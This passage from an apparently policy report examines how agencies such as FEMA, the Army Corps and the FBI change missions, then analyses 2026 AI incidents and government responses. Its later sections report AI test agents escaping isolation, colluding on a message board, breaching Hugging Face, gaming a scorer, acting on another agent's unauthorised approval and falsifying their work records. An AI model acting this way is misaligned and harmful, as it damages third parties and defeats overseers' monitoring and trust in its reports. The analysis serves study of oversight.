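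Brown kept FEMA employees repeating the slogan "all hazards" even as the offices for preparing for disasters and responding to them drifted apart. In 2004 officials rehearsed their response to a major hurricane in New Orleans, but FEMA's funding for the exercise ran out before they had decided how to handle evacuation, medical care or failed communications.

Katrina struck in August 2005, and all three became serious problems. Much of the failure lay outside FEMA, including badly built levees and a late evacuation order from local officials. Birkland accepts that the storm might have overwhelmed even the FEMA of the 1990s. Roberts thinks it would have done a lot of damage under Witt too, but that the agency was far better prepared then. He found that preparedness and natural disaster grants had grown slightly between 2001 and 2005, so a lack of money is not a good explanation.

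Witt had changed FEMA's staffing, but he could not control whom the next president chose as senior officials. In 2006 Congress returned responsibility for preparedness to FEMA and required its head to have experience in emergency management. Like the 1926 rule on carrier commands, this requirement was law, so a new leader could not drop it alone.

### Sweden's new crisis bodies

Swedish officials faced a related problem when they set up a Secretariat for Crisis Management, which opened in the Prime Minister's Office in 2007, and the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency, which replaced three older agencies in 2009. *For safety's sake* (Petridou and Sparf, 2017) studies how both came about, using documents and 17 interviews with officials and politicians.

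In 2001 a government commission proposed a central crisis unit, but Prime Minister Göran Persson kept it away from his office, partly because a badly handled crisis could bring down the government. In December 2004 a tsunami struck South-East Asia while about 30,000 Swedes were on holiday there. More than 500 of them died, and Persson's government appeared slow and disorganised. After a second commission repeated the proposal, Persson set up a small unit with little influence. He lost the 2006 election, and his successor, Fredrik Reinfeldt, then created a well-funded Secretariat that worked around the clock.

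Petridou and Sparf conclude that the first commission, the tsunami and the election were all necessary for the reforms to take the form they did. Individual officials mattered more afterwards, when the foreign, defence and justice ministries resisted the Secretariat as an intruder. The prime minister's state secretary, the Secretariat's first head and her deputy used three strategies to win them over:

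- **Listening.** They found out what information the ministries needed and supplied it, which made the Secretariat useful and less threatening.
- **Advertising early success.** They publicised crises that the Secretariat had handled well. One was the decision to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 2009. Researchers later linked the vaccine to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in young people, but the publicity had already helped.
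- **Picking up the phone.** They used personal contacts to settle problems quickly, which is easier in a small country where senior officials know one another.

Some interviewees had helped create the new bodies and may have overestimated their own influence. All three strategies also win support without changing anyone's career. One interviewee said the Secretariat lost some of its importance in Reinfeldt's second term, after its founders had left. In 2014, a new government led by Persson's party moved the Secretariat to the Justice Ministry.

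### How much credit leaders deserve

Successful leaders may get credit for changes that events and budgets made possible. Roberts takes this objection seriously in Witt's case. No catastrophic disaster struck during Witt's eight years, and his deputies deserve as much credit as he does. The Cold War had ended, so the congressional committees that oversaw civil defence were willing to give it up. The Academy had already written most of the reform plan.

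FEMA was also handing out more money. President Clinton declared more disasters than his predecessors and gave aid for snowstorms that earlier administrations had refused to cover. Roberts cites a study by Garrett and Sobel, who found that states important to the president's re-election received more disaster declarations in the 1990s. His own example is weaker. He says Clinton refused flood aid to Chicago because Illinois was not competitive, but he describes the state as solidly Republican in his 2004 paper and solidly Democratic in his later article.

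Still, FEMA's main disaster law was as vague under Witt as it had been before him. Earlier directors could legally have acted sooner in a disaster, but Roberts adds that they lacked the resources. Witt chose to focus on natural disasters, although the same law would also have allowed him to do more about terrorism.

Comparing leaders in similar circumstances gives a little evidence of how much leadership matters. In the 1920s the US Army had access to much the same aircraft technology as the Navy. Its best-known advocate of air power, Billy Mitchell, attacked his superiors in public, and a court martial ended his career in 1925. Moffett worked within the Navy and got much further. But armies and navies use aircraft differently, so personality was not the only reason.

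How an agency fares after its leader leaves is also evidence of how much the leader mattered. FEMA and the Swedish Secretariat both weakened after their leaders left, even though FEMA's grants had grown and the Secretariat still had the same prime minister. This suggests that the leaders mattered, not only events and budgets, though FEMA's case is less clear because it had also moved into a new department. Naval aviation continued to grow after Moffett's death, which suggests that he mattered less, but that may be because he had made sure that other aviators could rise through the ranks.

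## Outside professionals

The US Navy could train its own aviators because naval officers can learn to fly. But when a problem calls for a discipline that an agency's staff have never studied, the agency has to hire people trained in it. These outside professionals answer partly to their discipline's standards, and they can change the agency's mission even if its leaders never planned to change it.

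### How hiring can change a mission

In Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, Biber gives the example of an agency of civil engineers that has to study how its dams affect fish. Biber argues that the agency will have to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care more about fish than the engineers do.

The process starts with a duty that creates work the existing staff can't do. Outsiders have to be able to check the work, because otherwise the engineers can write a superficial study of the effects on fish themselves, and nobody will object. The agency also has to employ the scientists itself. Biber notes that many agencies pay consultants to write their environmental studies. Those agencies get the documents, but the same people still plan the projects.

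Scientists hired by an agency have to keep thinking like scientists. This is easier if they work alongside others from their field and keep in touch with colleagues at universities and wildlife agencies, who will think less of them if they sign a bad study. A lone biologist whose promotion depends on engineers may soon start to understate the harm that dams do to fish.

Finally, the scientists need a say over decisions. An engineer who is behind schedule can ignore a biologist's report unless it could delay or stop the dam. New specialists seldom have the rank to hold up a project themselves, so at first the power usually comes from outside the agency. For example, a judge may halt construction because the agency left its own biologist's findings out of the study.

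### The National Environmental Policy Act

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on January 1, 1970. The Act requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the likely effects and the alternatives, before taking any major action that significantly affects the environment. It also requires agencies to use the natural and social sciences together in their planning, which is difficult for an agency staffed by one profession.

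The Act's sponsors expected agencies that built roads and dams to ignore a policy declaration alone, so they added this action-forcing requirement. The Supreme Court has held that an agency may go ahead with a harmful project as long as it has properly considered the harm. According to Biber, by 2002 federal agencies were producing about 500 impact statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year.

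Courts soon let citizens use the Act to delay projects whose statements were missing or inadequate. The Army Corps of Engineers was an obvious target because environmentalists saw it as a symbol of careless construction. In *Agency Responses to NEPA* (first published in 1976), Andrews (1985) counts six lawsuits against the Corps in the Act's first eight months and at least eight defeats by the end of 1971. The Corps asked Congress for money and staff to carry out the Act. Its director of civil works testified that the Corps finally had the authority to spend time and money on something besides economic costs and benefits.

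Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examines the environmental specialists in the Corps and the Forest Service. As Biber reports, Taylor found that NEPA sped up the growth in their numbers at both agencies. He considered this the Act's greatest success, because each agency now contained a group that favoured environmental protection. The specialists were best at winning changes that cost a project little, and their success depended on outside pressure. Taylor was less sure that the Corps made better decisions in the end.

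A few years earlier, in *Can Organizations Change?* (1979), Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber had judged the Corps one of the most energetic federal agencies in adopting NEPA. But Biber cites their finding that the Corps often put its environmental staff in separate units, which had little influence on its priorities and existed mainly to get projects approved. Some offices relied on consultants, and the Corps as a whole still concentrated on large construction projects.

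The Forest Service's staff changed even more visibly. Until about 1970 most of its professionals were foresters. Ackerman (1990), in *Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service*, describes how wildlife biologists, geologists, archaeologists, sociologists and others joined them. Ackerman, a lawyer who had worked for the Service for ten years, attributes the change to both NEPA and the 1976 forest planning law, and says their effects are hard to tell apart.

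He also gives an example in which the specialists' power came from outsiders' ability to appeal. The Service often sold timber in roadless areas without studying the effect on wilderness, as courts had required. Some of its own staff objected, and they were right about the law, but managers went ahead with sales they thought nobody would challenge. They withdrew a sale only when an outsider appealed, because they expected to lose in court.

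Some employees did come to value the new work. In *What Do Forest Service Employees Think About NEPA?* (2021), one who joined in 1979 recalled a strong feeling that the real work was in the woods and not at a desk, but she said some of her colleagues now see NEPA as a way to influence projects. Stern et al. (2010) found that members of the teams who carry out most of the studies put more emphasis than other staff on reducing harm, but the line officers, who usually make the decisions, put the least emphasis on it and the most on efficiency.

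The Forest Service logged at record levels in the 1980s even though it had biologists on its staff. Harvests fell steeply only in the 1990s, and a Cato Institute article attributes the drop to the Endangered Species Act and the courts. If that is right, biologists had little effect on the Service's main business until harm to a species became a legal reason to stop a timber sale.

### The Soil Conservation Service

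The Soil Conservation Service, part of the Agriculture Department, helped farmers protect their land. Like the Corps, it also built dams and dug channels, and justified them by their economic benefits. Andrews found that it welcomed NEPA less than the Corps did, despite its work protecting land.

| | Corps of Engineers | Soil Conservation Service |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog of projects in 1970 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
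| Impact statements by the end of 1971 | 435 | 87 |
| Interpretation of NEPA | A new objective for planning | Support for its existing mission |
| Request for new money and staff | Early | None for at least two years |
| Lawsuits under NEPA | Six in the first eight months | The first in late 1971, about six by 1974 |

The Soil Conservation Service is a clear case of absorption. Because "conservation" was in its name, its officials could say they already did what the Act required. But they admitted they had little experience with water quality, wildlife habitat or wetlands. They sometimes agreed on design changes with fish and wildlife agencies, then declared a project had no significant effects and needed no environmental impact statement. The Service already employed several kinds of natural resource specialists as well as engineers, so a mixed staff was not enough to make it respond.

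Andrews thinks size explains part of the difference. The Corps had a much larger budget for water projects and more freedom to change its priorities. Environmental groups also paid less attention to the Soil Conservation Service, and the farm committees in Congress protected it. Laws passed in 1972 and 1973 authorized the Service to buy flood plains and manage water quality, but by the end of 1974 it had received neither the funds nor the delegated power to do so.

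The Service changed its approach and invested in expertise after it came under outside pressure and lost its first NEPA case, over Chicod Creek in North Carolina, in 1972. Its watershed administrator, an outspoken traditionalist, also retired. By 1974 the Service had rewritten its guidelines to give environmental quality equal weight with conserving resources and raising living standards. It had also begun ecological training that would eventually reach more than 400 staff in key positions.

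### Better documents for the same projects

Critics of NEPA say that the Corps learned to write better documents for the same projects. In *Effect of NEPA on the Corps of Engineers' New Melones Project* (1975), Randolph and Ortolano accepted that agencies were writing more and probably better statements but questioned whether the statements changed agencies' decisions.

Andrews's survey of the Corps and the Soil Conservation Service in late 1971 gives the critics some support. Corps officials reported that NEPA had made a substantive difference to about 6 percent of their authorised projects, and most of those were only postponed. Service officials also reported about 6 percent. The Corps had written five times as many statements as the Service but had not changed a larger share of its projects.

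The survey came early, though, when most projects in the backlog predated the Act. It also could not count projects that agencies never proposed. In his Legal Planet post, Biber notes that agencies have an incentive to design less harmful projects to avoid writing a full statement. This benefits the environment but doesn't show up in the statements. An agency may also drop useful work, however, such as thinning a forest to prevent fires.

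Lawsuits may have had effects beyond the projects challenged in court. About 27 percent of the Corps districts that answered the survey had faced a NEPA lawsuit, but those districts contained all the cancelled projects and 55 percent of the projects that NEPA affected. Officials seldom named a court decision as the reason for a change, so Andrews suggests that the threat of a lawsuit prompted many of the changes. Opponents may also have sued where the projects were worst, in which case officials might have changed some of them even without that threat.

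In a study of NEPA's first 25 years, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, called it a success because it had made agencies look hard at environmental consequences and brought the public into their decisions. The Council has an interest in reaching that conclusion. As Biber points out, the study also found that agencies usually begin planning long before the NEPA process starts and virtually ignore the Act when forming specific policies. Specialists may therefore arrive too late to change which project an agency chooses, as the Corps's expert reviewers did after 2007.

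The Corps's later actions are the best reply to the critics. In the early 1990s it formally made restoring ecosystems one of its primary missions, according to the National Academies' *Role of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers in Environmental Restoration*. Restoration and other environmental improvements made up a third of the new projects it proposed for fiscal year 2004, and it could now restore a wetland or river without attaching the work to a flood control project. In Virginia it planned new oyster reefs with marine scientists. The state had originally proposed something different, but the Corps chose to make all the reefs sanctuaries because it decided that the money from harvesting wouldn't make up for the ecological loss. That choice would have been hard for the old Corps, which justified projects by their economic benefits.

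Still, restoration suits an agency that prefers to build. The chief of engineers told fellow engineers in 1989 that they held "most of the keys" to the world's environmental problems, and the $8 billion Everglades plan gave them plenty of construction. Congress also made environmental protection one of the Corps's primary missions in 1990, so the specialists were not solely responsible for the change. The National Academies found that the Corps's methods for judging environmental effects were still incomplete and that it applied them inconsistently. The Corps's studies of traditional projects were poor enough that Congress ordered the 2007 reforms. The Corps clearly changed part of what it works on, but there is less evidence that it became more willing to reject a dam.

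### Economists in the Antitrust Division

Lawyers have always run most of the work of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes price-fixing and challenges mergers that would harm competition. In *Antitrust and the Triumph of Economics* (1991), the political scientist Marc Eisner describes how economists gained influence there. At first they mainly gathered figures for cases the lawyers had already chosen. In the 1970s the Division set up an Economic Policy Office, whose economists assessed possible cases for themselves and could advise the Division's head against cases the lawyers wanted to bring. In the 1980s the chief economist became one of the head's deputies.

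The Division also changed what it considered a failure. In the 1960s it could count blocking a merger between two fairly small rivals as a success. Economists asked whether the merger would raise prices, and regarded blocking a harmless one as a mistake. Over time, the Division brought fewer of the kinds of cases that economists thought did little for consumers and concentrated more on price-fixing.

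In a 1990 article, Eisner and Kenneth Meier found that the mix of cases followed the growing role of economists more closely than it followed changes of president. President Reagan's appointees certainly favoured the change, and he often gets the credit or blame for it. The courts helped too, because from the late 1970s the Supreme Court relied increasingly on economic reasoning, so a lawyer who ignored the economists was more likely to lose.

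The economists' views had also changed. In the 1950s many of them distrusted large companies and concentrated industries, and an Economic Policy Office that opened then would probably have recommended more merger cases. An agency that hires members of a profession tends to adopt the profession's current beliefs, and its mission may change again when those beliefs change.

### Intelligence analysts in the FBI

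After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI had to prevent terrorism as well as solve crimes. Its special agents knew how to build a case for trial, but prevention also required people who could combine information from many cases to identify threats to the country, even before anyone had committed a crime. The Bureau already had some intelligence analysts but treated them as support staff. Over the next decade or so, it increased their number from about 1,000 to about 3,000.

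The analysts' status rose much more slowly. Zegart, who has studied the Bureau's response to the attacks, describes analysts as second-class citizens in an organisation that agents ran. Even after 2001, some analysts had to answer phones and empty the bins. In 2015 the 9/11 Review Commission, which Congress had asked to examine the FBI's progress, found real improvement but concluded that intelligence analysis still lagged behind law enforcement. It said the Bureau did not do enough to treat analysts as a professional workforce with its own training and education needs.

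Analysts also had little access to the posts with the most power over investigations. Special agents in charge ran the field offices, so an analyst could rise within the intelligence side of the Bureau but would rarely command the agents who used the analysis. An agent could usually open, pursue and close a case without an analyst's approval, and could ignore an analyst who thought the agent was investigating the wrong group.

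Calling this a failure after only 14 years may be too harsh, since the Navy took about 24 to move from battleships to carriers. The Bureau did create senior intelligence posts, and some offices made good use of their analysts. But its new specialists, though far more numerous than the Antitrust Division's economists ever were, had less effect on their colleagues' daily work.

### Hiring that changes a mission

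The number of specialists is therefore a poor guide to their influence. It matters more whether people committed to the old purpose have to wait for the specialists' findings. Corps engineers could lose months in court if a study was inadequate. Antitrust lawyers had to persuade a head who also heard from the economists, and then a judge who might side with the economists. FBI agents rarely had to wait for an analyst. The same question applies to the researchers governments have hired into AI institutes.

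A legislature could give the specialists more independence by moving them to another agency. Vejjajiva (2023) proposes that the Environmental Protection Agency take over environmental reviews of logging from the Forest Service, because the Service's financial interest in timber sales may bias its judgment. The reviews would probably be more neutral. But like other checks by a second agency, they would do less to change the Service's own mission, because the reviewers would no longer sit in its meetings or compete for its senior posts.

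Outside support for specialists can also disappear. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases, and the administration and members of both parties in Congress also moved to curtail the Act. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb 2026) calls these changes the most consequential retrenchment in the Act's history. Federal permitting jobs, which include environmental scientists, have fallen by 20 to 30 percent since the start of that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps*. If agencies keep following their remaining specialists' advice when they could safely ignore it, that will be better evidence of a changed mission than anything they did under threat of a lawsuit.

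## The 2026 AI incidents as focusing events

The closest thing so far to a focusing event for misaligned AI happened in July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do it. That summer Anthropic, a rival developer, also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. The Hugging Face attack is easier to study because OpenAI published a detailed account and let outside researchers examine its records.

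### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack flawed software. An agent is an AI system that runs programs to work through a task in many steps. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board.

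Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

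Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly a search for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, not an attempt to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out the right flags without doing the tasks, but they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had got by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so days of intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

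OpenAI puts more weight on ordinary cheating. It says a primary driver of the incident was the agents' attempts to look up solutions online, and in July Fortune (2026) had also described the attack as a search for answers. The accounts may describe different stages, since OpenAI also says many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also took over part of a customer's application on another platform, Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products, and its account describes no physical harm.

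The attack fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and rare, had an identifiable victim, and suggested that worse harm was possible. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But the news came out in stages. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in, without knowing whose it was. OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21, and the explanations of the agents' behaviour followed on August 26. The companies therefore had more control over how the public learned of the event than an airline has after a crash. The damage was also hard to see, as it was at Three Mile Island, which makes it easier to argue that nothing fundamental went wrong.

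### A failure of containment or of alignment

One explanation, supported by OpenAI's own evidence, is that the company failed to contain and monitor a dangerous test. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also had tools to monitor a model's written reasoning as it works, but did not use them in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

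Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected service and let testing resume. The leaders handling the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

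If this explanation is right, existing agencies can do most of what the problem requires, because a cybersecurity regulator can ask for better isolation, monitoring and escalation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, likewise told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

A system can be misaligned without being hostile, though. If it goes through a stranger's servers to improve its test score, it is pursuing something its developer did not intend. The second explanation is based on this kind of misalignment, and its supporters can point out that weak containment explains how the agents got out but not why they tried.

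The training records give this explanation some support. OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their environment more often as one training run went on, and that training then reinforced the probing. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during that run, which contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

The agents' written reasoning also suggests that many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated over doing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then proceeded after another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. Other agents found the same message board and refused to join in, so opportunity alone can't explain why some agents took part.

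Some agents also tried to conceal their cheating. They researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. An agency that relies on such records to learn what a system did would need to know about this, even if the system never left its test environment again.

OpenAI evidently sees containment as only part of the problem, because it is also changing how it trains its models. It now rewards them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and is building training exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

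The evidence in this second case has gaps. OpenAI says only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July, and the outside researchers did not check this. Their investigation focused on July 7 to 13 and excluded both the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned fixes. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to review about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. A model's written reasoning is evidence of its motive but may be incomplete.

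The attack also differs from the hypothetical case of a system that behaves well in tests and hides an aim for later. These agents misbehaved during a test, wrote openly to one another about it, and were trying to get a passing score. The attack is strong evidence that AI systems can do harm nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting hidden aims.

Both explanations can be true, since the attack required both a weak boundary and agents that would cross it. But they imply different outcomes the next time a control fails. If training was part of the cause, better containment will make such failures rarer, but agents will still exploit those that remain. METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents. According to The Decoder, it proposes that they ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would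 address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### How US officials classified the problem

Officials first classified the Hugging Face breach as a computer intrusion. The company had already reported it to law enforcement when it disclosed the breach on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A June executive order had given officials a category for such cases before the breach happened, by treating advanced AI models as a cybersecurity risk. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticises the order as part of a contradictory policy.

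The Justice Department has since classified the wider problem as misuse. It set up a task force to coordinate its work on AI in a memorandum of October 13, and announced the task force on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the memorandum is about misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the task force would help keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

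The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit that description well. No foreign state or criminal had manipulated the agents, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Prosecutors could still ask whether the company broke the law, but they could answer that without finding out why the agents acted as they did. That focus is reasonable for a department that enforces laws against people and companies, but it becomes a problem if no other agency investigates why the agents did it.

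In his comments, President Trump treats AI mostly as a contest with China. *Trump names national intelligence chief* (AFP, in Khaleej Times, 2026) reports his two main arguments against tighter regulation: that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology. Neither argument addresses harm that an AI system causes without a person misusing it.

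### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration's main new body is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on October 4. Its name comes from his preferred term for AI. Trump had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed services, but so far it consists of senior officials who hold other jobs.

Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer and federal prosecutor, led the SEC in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists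 Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

The Force is supposed to keep America ahead in AI and also to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and argued that leading in AI would also make the country better able to deal with AI's risks. That could be true of some risks, but the Atomic Energy Commission's history is a reason to be wary of giving one body the job of both promoting a technology and keeping it safe.

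The Force has 120 days to write a report for the President on subjects including AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of regulating too much. The deadline is around February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement, and the report does not seem to have appeared by early November. The White House has released few details about the Force, so most of what the public knows about its charter comes from the press.

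Part of the charter covers incident reporting. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the *Journal*, says the Force will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Hindustan Times adds that the Force may consider whether AI developers should have a legal duty to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. This could lead to a new mandate, but probably only if Congress passed a law.

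A duty to report attempts to bypass safeguards might have helped in 2026. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet. But to report this, the company would have had to recognise what it was seeing, and it did not. A duty limited to breaches and hacks would not cover a hidden aim that a developer discovered in testing.

The Force held its first meeting in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter and asked the President's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third area is the best official opening for misalignment so far. It could cover whether people can correct or stop an AI system,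 but it could also refer to who has access to a model and who is liable for what it does.

Clayton also said that the meeting had settled how to carry out the voluntary accord AI executives signed at the White House in September, in which they committed to police themselves. He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has mentioned the risk-management methods of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models. Those methods may well suit a company that takes too many risks, but they would need additions to deal with an AI system that falsifies the records its examiners read.

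Democratic Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her party colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections. Democrats have an obvious interest in criticising the Force, but FEMA's decline after Witt gives some support to Trahan's objection.

### What the midterm elections showed

Public attention to AI was high by the November 3 elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They also took six governorships from Republicans. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned on hard-line positions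 against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems.

The most quoted evidence is an NBC News exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent of voters in the poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33 percent called them a major factor, and 76 percent said they would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes large majorities against local construction.

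The poll is harder to interpret on AI itself. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56 percent, but for "AI and data centers" together. Even if that wording is right, a voter worried about an electricity bill and a voter worried about losing control of AI would give the same answer. Voters also ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centres as concerns.

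The local ballot measures were also about buildings. Voters in ten states considered forty-one measures to restrict data centres, more than half of them in Ohio. By one count, the industry won only the contest in Harwood, North Dakota. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. The institute favours letting data centres be built where communities want them, but its caution is fair, because someone can vote for an extra planning review without opposing AI.

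People had practical reasons for opposing data centres. In August, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) identified electricity rates, water use and job creation as the main concerns. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centres also symbolise people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. Voters can see few other parts of the AI industry, so some of their general unease about AI is probably directed at data centres. But none of these concerns is about an AI system pursuing its own aims.

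There is better evidence that politicians are concerned about loss of control. AFP reported in October that attitudes to AI had soured in Washington and that OpenAI's run of incidents, starting with Hugging Face, had added to lawmakers' worries. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to find out the cause when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, and to advise Congress on a response, though it has no power to compel anyone to answer its questions.

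### Whether a policy window is open

A policy window is open, and the opportunity to act is greatest on the data centre problem. Voters can see the harm, many of the new officeholders promised to act, and states and towns already control permits and zoning. After Columbine, Congress chose the remedies it had the power to adopt, and governors may do the same. A moratorium on construction might slow AI development, but it would not give any agency a reason to investigate an AI system's goals.

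The window is also open for policies based on the containment explanation. The July attack had a definite victim, the remedies are familiar, and the Force is already reviewing how companies report incidents. Democrats have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight agenda, and bills before Congress also cover reporting.

The opening for misalignment is much narrower. Advocates of government action on it have OpenAI's admission that its models were misaligned, the independent investigation, the science advisers' study of model control, and the new caucus. They do not yet have many voters asking for such action, or an agency whose officials describe the July attack as the kind of failure the agency exists to prevent. They could still get part of what they want through an incident-reporting law if it required companies to investigate why a system acted as it did.

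The new Congress starts in January 2027, and its leaders have not agreed on who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't taken a public position on the idea. If the existing committees divide the subject, each will probably take the part it knows best.

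Another scandal is competing for the same hearings. In November, a controversy over sales to China by Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, led members of both parties to demand investigations and tighter export controls. The controversy keeps AI in the news, but as an issue of trade and espionage.

Democrats also can't pass much alone. With 56 senators, they are four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A statute on misalignment would need Republican support and probably the President's signature. The Force's report could make passage easier if it treats control over AI systems as a separate problem, or harder if it concludes that existing authorities are enough.

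Further incidents could matter more than the report. If agents escaped again despite OpenAI's new monitoring, the July attack would be harder to explain as a lapse in containment. A year without incidents would make that explanation more convincing and give officials less reason to examine how developers train their systems.

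## Existing AI bodies and their capacity to take on misalignment

The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Commission's AI Office already examine advanced AI systems. All three began between November 2023 and January 2024, so they have had little time to form the habits that hold back older agencies, but also little time to build up funding, legal powers or stable leadership.

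### Origins and legal powers

The British body began under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as the AI Safety Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that its aims included tackling the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the risk of humanity losing control of a superintelligent system. Its job therefore covered the worst outcome of misalignment from the start. But the institute has no statute of its own, so ministers can rename it, move it or close it. They have already renamed it the AI Security Institute, and Computer Weekly reports that Andy Burnham's government decided to move it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At the end of November 2026, the institute's website still placed it in the science department.

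The American body also started as an AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It has no basis in statute either. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to make it permanent and give it $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress sits in January, he will have to start again. Boin and colleagues found that agencies created by statute last longer, which suggests that the bill would help the body survive as well as fund it.

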